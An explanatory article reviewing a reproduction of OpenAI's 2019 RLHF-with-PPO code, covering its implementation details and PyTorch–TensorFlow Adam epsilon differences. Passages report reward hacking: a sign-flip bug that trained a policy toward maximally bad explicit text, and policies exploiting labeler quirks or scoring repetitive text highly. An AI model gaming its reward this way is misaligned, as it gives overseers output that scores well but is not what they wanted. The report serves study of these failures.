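# "The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO": reproducing OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code

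## What did the authors reproduce, and how closely did it match?

*The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* is a technical blog post by Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra. Hugging Face, which hosts open machine learning models and software, published it on October 24, 2023, and the machine learning conference ICLR published a second version in its 2024 blog track. The post covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce outputs that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. OpenAI published a paper using this method in 2019, along with some of the code. Huang and colleagues rebuilt that code with current tools and checked their version against the original.

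They wanted to match the original code's learning curves (plots of a training metric against training steps) on two writing-style tasks, list the implementation details involved in doing so, and provide a short, readable reference implementation. OpenAI had used TensorFlow 1, an early version of Google's machine learning framework. The rewrite uses PyTorch and JAX, frameworks that open-source researchers now favor. In their conference abstract, Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) call the details important and often overlooked. They offer the code only for learning, and refer anyone who wants to train larger models to TRL, Hugging Face's library for doing so.

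### How the 2019 method works

The original paper is *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019). They began with GPT-2, a language model that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In the style tasks, the input $x$ was a book excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and the output $y$ was a 24-token continuation.

GPT-2 first wrote four continuations of each excerpt, and a paid labeler picked the best. Ziegler and colleagues asked for choices because people had trouble giving consistent scores on an absolute scale. They then used the choices to train a reward model $r$, a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that turns an excerpt and its continuation into a single score. If the labeler picked continuation $b$, training raises the fraction

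$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}},$$

which is the probability that the reward model assigns to that choice. Afterwards they rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the untuned GPT-2. A score of 2 therefore means two standard deviations better than GPT-2's usual output, in the reward model's estimate.

The last step trains the policy $\pi$, the language model that is supposed to improve. It starts as an exact copy of the reference model $\rho$, which never changes. The policy earns the reward model's score minus a KL penalty, an amount that grows as its token probabilities move away from the reference model's:

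$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \rho(y|x)\bigr].$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. One reason for the penalty is that the reward model has only been trained on text resembling GPT-2's, so its scores may mean little on other text. In the style tasks, labelers judged style, so Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

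In one sample from the 2023 rewrite, the narrator of the excerpt stuffs a french fry in their mouth and feels bummed. The policy, which was being trained for positive sentiment, continued with "I'm genuinely happy with my stay here with no regret" and a line about an amazing sister. The reward model scored this 2.79. Subtracting $\beta$ (about 0.165) times the bracketed difference (5.46) left a total reward of 1.89.

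The algorithm that does the training is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO samples a batch of outputs and then makes several updates on that same batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the text. The probability ratio tracks the difference for each token $a_t$, given the text $s_t$ before it:

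$$\text{ratio}_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's current parameters and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ for those it had when it sampled the batch. PPO then maximizes a clipped objective, which *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives in this form:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\text{ratio}_t\,\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\text{ratio}_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right].$$

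The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the outcome after a token was than the value head predicted. The value head is an extra output of the policy network that predicts the remaining reward. In the experiments here, $\epsilon$ is 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage and the updates have already made it 1.3 times as likely, clipping treats the ratio as 1.2, so raising the probability further doesn't increase the objective. If the token has a negative advantage but has still become 1.3 times as likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, which is lower, so the gradient still reduces the token's probability.

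Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the untuned model over the whole run. In 2019, a run consisted of two million continuations in batches of 1,024, with four passes over each batch.

### What OpenAI found and what it released

Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to reward "positive and happy" continuations for the sentiment task and "vividly descriptive" ones for descriptiveness. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 using 5,000 comparisons. Labelers preferred the trained model to the untuned one 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness, by majority vote of three people on 1,024 excerpts.

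These margins are large, but the judges were not independent. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) acknowledges that the same labelers supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because a model can succeed by exploiting the labelers' quirks. Their own preferences often differed from the labelers'. On sentiment, they agreed with the labelers' pick among four options 38% of the time and with each other about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They also left error bars off the human evaluations because they had no estimate of how much results varied between training runs.

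In the original experiments, a model trained on 20,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 5,000. It also made almost no difference whether labelers judged only the untuned model's text before training (offline collection) or kept judging new text as the policy changed (online). Preferences between the offline and online models split 50–50 for sentiment and 48–52 for descriptiveness.

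OpenAI released code only for offline data collection. This seems to matter little for the style tasks, but it matters more for summarization, the paper's other application, where Ziegler and colleagues found online collection important.

The restriction on model size is more serious. The public code worked only with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, about a sixth of the number in the main experiments. The human labels OpenAI released came from runs of the larger model, so anyone using them with this code trains a small model on judgments of a larger model's writing. The 88% and 86% figures also come from a model that the public code could not train. The release has no code for generating labels, according to the README preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *lm-human-preferences*, an index copy of the repository.

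### Running the old code

Huang and colleagues had to get the 2019 code working before they could compare results, and some of its data was missing. According to a later copy of the README, OpenAI moved its files from Google's cloud to Microsoft's Azure, and the code "may no longer work". In *About bookCorpus and tldr/train-subset.json*, the Hugging Face user shuyuthriving asked for copies of the book passages and Reddit posts because OpenAI's were no longer available. Huang and colleagues used similar public datasets instead and conceded that this "may or may not cause a performance difference".

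For the style tasks, the substitute was a public copy of BookCorpus, the book collection OpenAI had used. The copy has spaces around punctuation and, in the samples, no capital letters, whereas the excerpts in the 2019 paper look like ordinary prose. This difference could shift the scores a little, but it should not bias a comparison between two programs that both use the copy.

OpenAI's code also had strict hardware requirements. Many training programs use gradient accumulation, which processes a large batch in small pieces and adds up the results before each update, so a single graphics processor (GPU) can do the work of several. OpenAI's code instead splits the batch across eight GPUs, and it runs out of memory on one. It also ran out of memory on eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs with 16 gigabytes each. It needed eight V100s with 32 gigabytes each, and the authors found just one cloud machine type,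 from Amazon, that offered them.

They ruled out the newer A100 GPU because, they wrote, TensorFlow 1.x is "incompatible with Cuda 8+". They probably meant compute capability, the number NVIDIA gives to generations of its hardware. They can't have meant the version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running general programs on its GPUs, because OpenAI's README requires CUDA 10.0. According to NVIDIA's compatibility guide for the Ampere generation, Ampere GPUs such as the A100 start at compute capability 8.0, and the CUDA 10 compilers produce native code only for the 7.x generations and below.

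One user's experience fits this reading. In *RTX A6000 and TensorFlow 1.13.1*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user reports that the README's combination of TensorFlow 1.13.1 and CUDA 10.0 found no GPU on a machine with an Ampere card. This obstacle applies to the standard builds, but NVIDIA maintained its own build of TensorFlow 1.15 with CUDA 11, which runs on the A100. Huang and colleagues do not mention trying it.

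### How close the curves came

Once the old code was running, the authors trained the 124-million-parameter model on both style tasks in both codebases. They describe the resulting learning curves as "nearly identical".

Huang's repository for the rewrite, *lm-human-preference-details* (under the username vwxyzjn), gives the conditions of the comparison. Both programs used the same data, processing steps, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and starting weights. The charts cover ten random seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices) for each task. Using several seeds matters because Ziegler and colleagues had found that runs differing only in seed sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, so a match between two single runs could have been luck.

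The comparison also covered much more than the reward. The repository's plotting command includes seventeen metrics, among them the KL divergence from the reference model, the losses, the value head's errors and the fraction of tokens that PPO clipped. Two programs with different faults might reach similar rewards in different ways, but they would be much less likely to match on all of these metrics by accident. I think this match is the best evidence that the rewrite does what the original does.

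Huang and colleagues judged the match from the plots and did not quantify the remaining gap. The matching runs used a custom version of the Adam optimizer, written to copy TensorFlow's behavior, because PyTorch's version trained differently. The authors compared their program with new runs of OpenAI's program, not with records of OpenAI's 2019 training.

Some settings also differ from the paper's. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL divergence of 10 in the sentiment task and 6 in the descriptiveness task, while the reproduction used 6 for both. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 further on BookCorpus before the style tasks. The reproduction's repository lists only the pretrained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 as its starting point and does not mention this extra training.

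In the Hugging Face version of the post, the authors promise another experiment with different base models ("e.g., gpt2-xl, falcon-1b"), but they don't include it. The larger gpt2-xl appears only in the optimizer tests, and falcon-1b isn't mentioned again. The evidence for matching curves therefore covers one small model on two tasks. The authors did not reproduce the summarization results because they found the training slow and brittle.

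### Which kind of reproduction this was

"Reproduction" can mean rerunning the original researchers' released code, writing new code that behaves the same way, or confirming the finding itself. Here, confirming the finding would mean showing that people prefer the trained model's writing.

The Association for Computing Machinery's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) calls a result "reproduced" when another team obtains it with the original authors' materials, and "replicated" when the team uses materials it developed "completely independently". Huang and colleagues reran OpenAI's old code with substitute data, then wrote their own version. They consulted OpenAI's source as they wrote, and they link most of the details they describe to particular lines of it. That was the right way to find out what the code does, but the rewrite is not an independent replication, since a mistake in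 the original could have been copied into it.

They did not attempt the third kind and collected no new human judgments, so their curves show that the reward model's scores rose but not whether readers would like the results. The samples give some reason to doubt that readers would prefer the higher-scoring text. In one rerun of OpenAI's code, the sentiment policy produced "He's a nice guy. I think he's a nice guy." The reward model scored it at 2.71, far above the untuned model's average of about zero.

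## Which details did the authors find in the code, and what does each one do?

Huang and colleagues list twenty numbered details: six general ones, three on the reward model and eleven on policy training. In their 2019 paper, Ziegler and colleagues fully described seven of these and partly described another eight. The remaining five appear only in the code.

| Detail | In the 2019 paper? |
|---|---|
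| Reward model and value head read excerpt and continuation together | Partly (reward model only) |
| Separate padding token; cutting of long excerpts | No |
| Position numbers that ignore padding | No |
| Fixed-length sampling, even past an EOS token | Partly (the length) |
| Excerpts that start and end with a period | Yes |
| Truncation at a period; score of −1 without one | Yes |
| Score read at the last token | Partly (ambiguous wording) |
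| Random initialization of the reward layer | Partly (not the scale) |
| Normalization before and after reward training | Partly (not the timing) |
| Per-token KL penalty | Partly (whole-text formula) |
| Adaptive KL coefficient | Yes |
| Whitening of rewards and advantages | No |
| Logits divided by the temperature | Yes |
| Value head that starts at zero | No |
| No dropout | Yes |
| Different random seed on each GPU | No |
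| Learning rate that falls to zero | Partly (the single reward-model epoch) |
| Discount factor of 1 | Yes |
| Batches and minibatches | Yes |
| Clipped value function | Indirectly (it names the PPO2 code) |

### Preparing the text

A GPU processes a batch of texts as a rectangular grid, so they must all be the same length. OpenAI's code cuts excerpts longer than 64 tokens and fills shorter ones with a padding token. Padding matters more in the 2023 experiments than in 2019 because the substitute book data consists of single sentences rather than longer excerpts. One excerpt in vwxyzjn's logs is just "she shivered.", which leaves about sixty positions to fill.

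GPT-2 has no padding token, so many programmers pad with the EOS token, which marks the end of a text. OpenAI used a separate token ID, 50259, which lies outside GPT-2's vocabulary. The code hides padding from the model, so if padding and EOS shared a token, it would hide real EOS tokens too. Huang and co-authors warn in a 2024 follow-up on summarization that a model trained with a shared token may not learn to stop writing.

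Besides hiding the padding tokens, OpenAI's code keeps them from changing the position numbers that GPT-2 receives for the real tokens. It numbers each token by how many real tokens come before it. In the post's example, the text is "usually", two padding tokens, and then ", he would", and the code numbers these six tokens 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3. The comma gets position 1, just as it would without padding. Counting every token would put it at 3, and the model's predictions for the same words would then depend on the amount of padding.

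Huang and colleagues got the same outputs from Hugging Face's library by moving the padding to the left and supplying the position numbers themselves. At the comma, for instance, the first output is −111.304 in both programs. But the library already corrects the positions when the model generates text. Huang and colleagues wrote in a code comment that "generation collapsed" when they supplied the numbers there as well.

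The policy then generates exactly 24 tokens. It can choose any token in the vocabulary at each step, and it continues even after an EOS token. Hugging Face's library can stop at the EOS token, so the authors had to turn this off. They did so in the pretrained model's own configuration, because it overrode the setting they passed separately. They say OpenAI's later summarization code does stop at the EOS token, but in the follow-up, the Hugging Face team suspects that it samples the full length and then blanks out everything after the EOS token.

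After generating a continuation, the code looks for the first period at or after token 16. It replaces everything after that period with padding and passes the shortened text to the reward model. If there is no such period, the code sets the score to −1 regardless of the reward model's output. Ziegler and colleagues wanted continuations that end roughly where a sentence ends, because people find those easier to compare.

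During policy training, the program keeps a continuation that lacks a period and sets its score to −1. The post calls this step "rejection sampling", but that term means discarding a sample and drawing another, which Ziegler and colleagues did only for text they showed to labelers. The penalty is fairly mild, since −1 is one standard deviation below GPT-2's average, and a continuation that would otherwise score −2 scores higher without a period.

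OpenAI's code also selects excerpts that start and end with a period. The authors turned this filter off because they thought the substitute data was already divided that way, but one excerpt in their logs ends with a question mark and a closing quotation mark.

### Scoring the text

The reward model and the value head both read the excerpt together with the continuation, 88 tokens in all. They produce a number at every position, based only on the text up to that point. In one of the post's examples, the number at the word "eyes" is based only on "he was quiet for a minute, his eyes". The code therefore uses the reward model's number at the last position, the only one based on the whole text. Truncation often leaves padding at that position, but this should do no harm, because in the OpenAI outputs shown in the post, each padding token repeats the output of the last real token before it.

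The score comes from a final layer whose initial weights are drawn from a normal distribution. Huang and colleagues write it as $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/\sqrt{d+1})$, where $d$ is the width of the network (768 in the small GPT-2). They think the $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(d+1))$ in OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper is a typo.

There is probably no typo, because the second entry in this notation can be either the variance or its square root, the standard deviation. A variance of 1/769 equals a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{769}$, about 0.036. Huang and colleagues put a standard deviation in that slot when they explain normalization. Ai2's *reward modeling*, the documentation of an open-source training script, cites the 2020 paper and also sets the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. This gives the first scores a typical size of about 1, provided the layer's inputs are about that size too. Anyone who read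 the post's formula as a variance would start with weights about five times too large.

Training then leaves the general level of the scores arbitrary. The reward model learns from differences between four scores, so adding 100 to all four would change nothing. But the −1 penalty and the KL coefficient $\beta$ only make sense on a known scale. The code therefore replaces each score $r$ with $gr + b$, where $g$ is a gain and $b$ a bias. Suppose the scores on GPT-2's own continuations have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The new scores have mean $g\mu + b$ and standard deviation $g\sigma$, and setting these to 0 and 1 gives

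$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu}{\sigma}.$$

For example, if the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, the gain is 0.5 and the bias is −1.5, so a raw score of 7 becomes 2.

The code does this once before it trains the reward model and again afterwards. *Preference learning for ABC music generation* (gwern, 2019) adapts the program to Irish folk tunes, and its patch shows many of OpenAI's original settings. One is the number of samples for this step, 256, which is enough to estimate the mean to within about a sixteenth of a standard deviation.

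### Turning the score into a reward

PPO uses a reward for each token, but the reward model gives only one score per continuation. The code adds that score to the last token's reward and subtracts a KL penalty from every token's reward, based on how far the policy drifted at that token. The log probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the per-token penalties add up to the whole-text penalty in Ziegler and colleagues' formula.

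The post's example is the continuation ", he would" after "usually", with a reward-model score of 0.4. The last row below subtracts the penalty, using a coefficient of 0.15, the starting value in the style tasks.

| | "," | "he" | "would" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability, reference model | −3.3213 | −4.9980 | −3.8690 |
| Log probability, policy after an update | −3.6528 | −5.0406 | −3.2339 |
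| Difference | −0.3315 | −0.0426 | 0.6351 |
| Reward | 0.0497 | 0.0064 | 0.3047 |

The policy has made "would" almost 1.9 times as likely, which lowers its reward by 0.095. Its reward rises slightly on the other two tokens, which have become less likely. A negative difference on one token is normal because the KL divergence is an average over many samples, and only that average can't be negative. These numbers come from the Hugging Face version of the post. The ICLR version misprints the policy's log probabilities by repeating the reference model's values and dropping the first minus sign.

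Both versions also get the sign of the penalty wrong. They add $\beta$ times the difference to the score, which would give "would" a reward of 0.495 and encourage the policy to drift. The programs subtract it. In one sample that vwxyzjn logged from OpenAI's code, the score is 1.86, the KL term is 7.88 and the total is 0.68, which is the score minus 0.15 times the KL term.

The KL coefficient is supposed to change during training, but it works out to 0.15 in all six logged samples from OpenAI's code. In the rewrite's samples, it works out to about 0.165 for sentiment and 0.37 for descriptiveness. OpenAI's program may use the starting coefficient to calculate the totals it prints.

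Sign errors in this part of the code can have serious effects. In 2019, while reorganizing their code at OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. They explain that this alone would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. In the reward formula, reversing the total reward gives $-r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which rewards the policy for moving away from normal language. Flipping the penalty as well gives $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which trains the policy to produce the worst-scoring text that is still fluent.

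Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when the run had finished. OpenAI describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Checking that the text was fluent, or that the policy stayed close to the reference model, would not have caught this bug.

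The coefficient $\beta$ adapts during training. After each batch, the code compares the measured KL divergence with a target and multiplies $\beta$ by

$$1 + \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right)\cdot\frac{n}{10{,}000},$$

where $n$ is the number of continuations in the batch. Take a target of 6, a measured KL of 9 and a batch of 512, the original setting in the patch by gwern. The policy is 50% over the target, which clipping reduces to 20%. The multiplier is 1 + 0.2 × 0.0512 = 1.01024, so $\beta$ rises from 0.15 to about 0.1515. Even at this maximum rate, $\beta$ needs 68 batches to double. The slow pace keeps one unusual batch from upsetting the balance between score and penalty.

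The paper uses a constant 0.1 instead of $n/10{,}000$, and the two are about equal at its batch size of 1,024. The patch shows that the released settings halve the batch size to 512 and the length of the run to one million continuations.

Huang and colleagues describe this controller loosely. They write that it compares the current policy with the "previous policy", but Ziegler and colleagues measure the distance from the reference model. A target of 6 would make little sense for one update, since PPO keeps each update small. Huang and colleagues also write that the coefficient changes when the KL divergence leaves a target range, but in their function any departure from the target changes it, and the 20% limit only caps the size of the change. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers have since returned to a small fixed coefficient, or dropped the KL term in many recipes for training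 reasoning models.

Before PPO uses the rewards, the code whitens them, or rescales them to unit variance. The post's example has nine rewards, from 1.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1. Their mean is 1.6, and their squared distances from it add up to 0.6. TensorFlow divides this sum by nine and gets a variance of 0.0667. PyTorch by default divides by eight, a common correction for small samples, and gets 0.075. The code then divides each reward's distance from the mean by the standard deviation and adds the mean back. The whitened rewards range from 0.051 to 3.149 with TensorFlow's variance and from 0.139 to 3.061 with PyTorch's.

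The two scales differ by a factor of $\sqrt{9/8}$, or about 6%. For a batch of 512 continuations, which has 12,288 token rewards, the difference is only 0.004%. The authors matched TensorFlow's formula, though a difference this small could hardly have changed their curves.

The code keeps the mean when it whitens rewards and sets it to zero when it whitens advantages. The `shift_mean` switch controls this. Huang and colleagues write that setting it to true adds the mean back, but their function does so when it is false. A programmer who followed their description would do the reverse of what OpenAI did, centering the rewards but not the advantages.

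### Updating the policy

A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, or logit, and converts these scores to probabilities. OpenAI's code first divides the logits by a temperature of 0.7, which favors likely tokens. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, it is 2.7 times as likely without this step and 4.2 times as likely with it. The code has to scale the logits when it samples tokens and again when it later computes the probabilities of those tokens. Otherwise PPO adjusts a different distribution from the one the text was sampled from. When Huang and colleagues left the scaling out of the second step in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

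Dropout causes a similar mismatch. It switches off random parts of a network during training, so two passes over the same text give different probabilities. According to the 2024 follow-up from Hugging Face, this means that PPO's probability ratio is no longer 1 before the first update and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues had already stated that they trained without dropout.

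The value head starts with all its weights at zero, so at first it predicts a reward of zero everywhere. Huang and colleagues don't explain why. In both versions of the post, what seems to be the start of an explanation breaks off after "This is". A likely reason is that random predictions would add noise to the first advantages, while zero is a sensible guess because normalization has set the average score to zero. During training, the code clips the value head's predictions to limit how far they move from the predictions made when the policy sampled the batch. This resembles the clipping of the policy and comes from OpenAI's earlier PPO2 code.

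With a discount factor of 1, a reward counts as much at the end of a continuation as at the start. This matters because the reward model's score arrives only at the last token. With a factor of 0.99, common elsewhere in reinforcement learning, the first of 24 tokens would get credit for only 79% of that score.

In each pass over a batch, the program shuffles the samples, divides them into minibatches and updates the policy after each minibatch. The style tasks make four passes over each batch, with one minibatch per pass, so a run of one million continuations has about 7,800 updates. The authors added a smaller unit, the micro-batch, for gradient accumulation. The learning rate falls steadily to zero over the run. The reward model's learning rate also falls to zero during training, and the model trains for only one pass over the roughly 5,000 labels to avoid overfitting.

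OpenAI's code gives each of the eight GPUs a different random seed, so that they sample with different random numbers. But it shuffles the book excerpts with the same seed on every GPU, which the authors think is a bug. A batch of 512 would then hold only 64 different excerpts, each with eight continuations, unless another part of the program divides the excerpts among the GPUs.

### Which details did they test?

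The authors report an effect on training for only one of the twenty details, temperature scaling, and they give no curves or number of runs for it. They tested the Adam optimizer, which has its own section in the post, much more thoroughly.

The sign of the KL penalty, the position numbers and the absence of dropout hardly need an experiment, because they follow from what the algorithm is supposed to compute. That reasoning doesn't justify value clipping, reward whitening or the exact scale of the initial weights. OpenAI may have tuned these carefully or carried them over from older code.

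The matching learning curves don't show which details were necessary, because the rewrite included all of them at once. A program without some of them might have produced the same curves. Testing this would require removing one detail at a time, which would take 400 training runs for all twenty details on both tasks with ten seeds each. In the follow-up, the Hugging Face team compared runs with and without reward whitening, but on summarization and with different models.

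## Why did the same optimizer setting train differently in PyTorch and TensorFlow?

With PyTorch's standard Adam optimizer, the PyTorch reproduction changed the policy much more in its first updates than OpenAI's TensorFlow code did on the same data. The cause was a small constant called epsilon. PyTorch and TensorFlow add it at different points in the calculation, so the same epsilon value gives slightly different algorithms in the two frameworks.

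### How Adam works

For each parameter of a network, training calculates a gradient $g_t$, which measures how much a small change in that parameter would change the loss. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, uses two running averages for each parameter instead:

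$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

The first average follows the recent gradients and the second follows their squares. With the usual values, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a new gradient contributes 10% to the first average and its square contributes 0.1% to the second. (These settings are unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$, and Adam's $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to PPO's clipping limit.)

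Both averages start at zero, so they are far too small at first. After one step with gradient $g$, $m_1$ is only $0.1g$ and $v_1$ is only $0.001g^2$. Adam corrects this bias by dividing:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

At step 1, the corrected values of $m$ and $v$ are exactly $g$ and $g^2$. The correction to $m$ fades within a few dozen steps, but the correction to $v$ takes a few thousand.

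The parameter then moves by the learning rate $\alpha$ times $\hat m_t / (\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon)$. Without epsilon, the scale of the gradients would cancel out, and a parameter with gradients of a millionth would move as far as one with gradients of a thousandth. Epsilon prevents division by zero, but it also shrinks the updates to parameters whose gradients are small compared with it. Kingma and Ba suggest $10^{-8}$, while the post's example uses $10^{-5}$, which is a thousand times larger.

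### Where each framework adds epsilon

PyTorch follows the main algorithm in Kingma and Ba's paper. TensorFlow follows a reordered version from the same paper, which Kingma and Ba describe as more efficient but less clear. The reordered version moves both bias corrections into the learning rate and adds epsilon to the uncorrected $\sqrt{v_t}$. Writing both rules in terms of $\sqrt{v_t}$ shows the difference:

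$$\text{PyTorch:}\quad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\hat m_t\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

$$\text{TensorFlow:}\quad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\hat m_t\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t} + \hat\varepsilon}$$

Only the last term differs. Since both rules come from the original paper, neither is a bug. They would be identical if $\hat\varepsilon$ equaled $\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$, but that value changes at every step, and each framework accepts only a fixed number. With that number set to $10^{-5}$ in both, the effective constants are:

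| Update | PyTorch | TensorFlow | TensorFlow's constant is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 32 times |
| 10 | $1.0\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 10 times |
| 100 | $3.1\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 | $8.0\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 1.3 times |

This matters more when the gradient is small. If a parameter has a gradient of $10^{-6}$ at step 1, PyTorch moves it by $10^{-6}/(10^{-6}+10^{-5})$, or 9.1% of the learning rate. In TensorFlow, $\sqrt{v_1}$ is $3.2\times10^{-8}$, much smaller than $10^{-5}$, so the parameter moves by 0.32% of the learning rate. PyTorch's step is about 29 times as large. If the gradient is $10^{-3}$, the steps are 99% and 76% of the learning rate, and PyTorch's is about 1.3 times as large.

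For parameters with very small gradients, TensorFlow's step is about 3% of PyTorch's at the first update, 31% at the hundredth and 80% at the thousandth. The effect resembles warmup, which starts with a low learning rate and raises it gradually, but it mainly affects parameters with small gradients. PyTorch's larger steps also come at the start of the run, when OpenAI's learning rate is highest. The two rules differ noticeably for about the first thousand updates, roughly an eighth of a run in the style tasks.

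### Replaying OpenAI's data

Comparing two reinforcement learning programs is difficult because the policy generates its own training data. A small difference in the first update changes the next batch of text, which changes the rewards and then every later update. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by saving the excerpts, continuations and rewards from a run of OpenAI's code and training on those records in their own program. They also saved OpenAI's metrics from the first two epochs as the correct values to compare against. Then they tried PyTorch's Adam and a custom version that follows TensorFlow's formula.

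| Metric | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | Custom TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Fraction of tokens clipped | 0.0046 | 0.0202 | 0.0052 |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the change in log probability | 0.00072 | 0.00467 | 0.00073 |

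With PyTorch's Adam, the KL divergence was about six times as large as with TensorFlow's, and PPO clipped 4.4 times as many tokens. Changing PyTorch's formula to match TensorFlow's removed nearly all of the difference, which is strong evidence that the placement of epsilon caused it.

The sample was small. The clipped fractions match 7, 31 and 8 tokens out of 1,536, which is 64 continuations of 24 tokens each, or one GPU's share of a batch of 512. The largest and smallest ratios each come from a single token. But all three optimizers processed the same text, so chance differences in sampling can't explain the gap between them.

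The variances imply that log probabilities typically changed about 2.5 times as much with PyTorch's Adam as with TensorFlow's. That is far less than the factor of 29 in the example above, probably because parameters with larger gradients account for most of the change in the policy. Both changes were tiny in absolute terms. Over a 24-token continuation, the KL divergence is about 0.057 with PyTorch and 0.009 with TensorFlow, compared with the run's target of 6.

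*Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* (2026), a study of ordinary language model training, isolates the optimizer more strictly than Huang and colleagues did. It feeds the recorded gradients of one run to a second copy of Adam that differs only in epsilon. Huang and colleagues replayed the data, so their gradients could differ after the first update. Replaying the data is more useful for debugging a whole program, though, because the mistake may be in the gradient calculation.

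### Did the difference matter over a full run?

Huang and colleagues then trained complete runs with both versions of Adam. On the small gpt2 model, performance was "roughly similar". On gpt2-xl, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, PyTorch's Adam produced much larger spikes in the reward model's score and the KL divergence than TensorFlow's did, especially on the sentiment task. With one random seed, the KL divergence reached 17.5, almost three times the target. The adaptive KL coefficient changes too slowly to reduce an early spike much.

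"The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO" concludes that larger models "get affected more" and calls the spike a sign of over-optimization, in which the score rises while the writing gets worse. The spike is consistent with that, but the paper reports no human ratings of the gpt2-xl outputs. The claim about size rests on two models, and gpt2-xl may have been affected more because it needs a lower learning rate, in which case anything that enlarged its early steps would do more damage.

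However, model size could plausibly matter. According to *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), gradients shrink as networks get wider, so any fixed epsilon eventually outweighs them. It cites gradient norms approaching $10^{-8}$ in models with 1.2 billion parameters, close to the size of gpt2-xl. Smaller gradients would put more of the network's parameters in the range where the two formulas give different results. *Don't be lazy* (2025) therefore derives rules for reducing epsilon as networks get wider and deeper. In *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), updates began to vanish when every layer shared one epsilon, though that experiment raised epsilon to imitate larger models. None of these papers involves reinforcement learning or shows how large the effect should be in gpt2-xl.

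Huang and colleagues also suggest that the optimizer "might be related" to a well-known problem in which the measured KL divergence becomes negative. The average change in log probability was 1.7 times as large with PyTorch as with TensorFlow, so they expect the KL penalty in the next batch to be 1.7 times as large too. Training might then mainly reduce the penalty and push the KL divergence below zero.

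This is a conjecture, and I doubt it is the full explanation. The factor of 1.7 comes from text that the old policy generated. On new text from the updated policy, the penalty should grow about sixfold, as the KL divergence does. More importantly, a policy trained only to reduce the penalty would return to the reference model, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero. A persistently negative average suggests instead that the program sampled text from one set of probabilities and calculated the penalty with another, for instance because of a temperature mismatch. Large updates might worsen such a mismatch, but Huang and colleagues report no experiment on this.

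### Later evidence on epsilon and warmup

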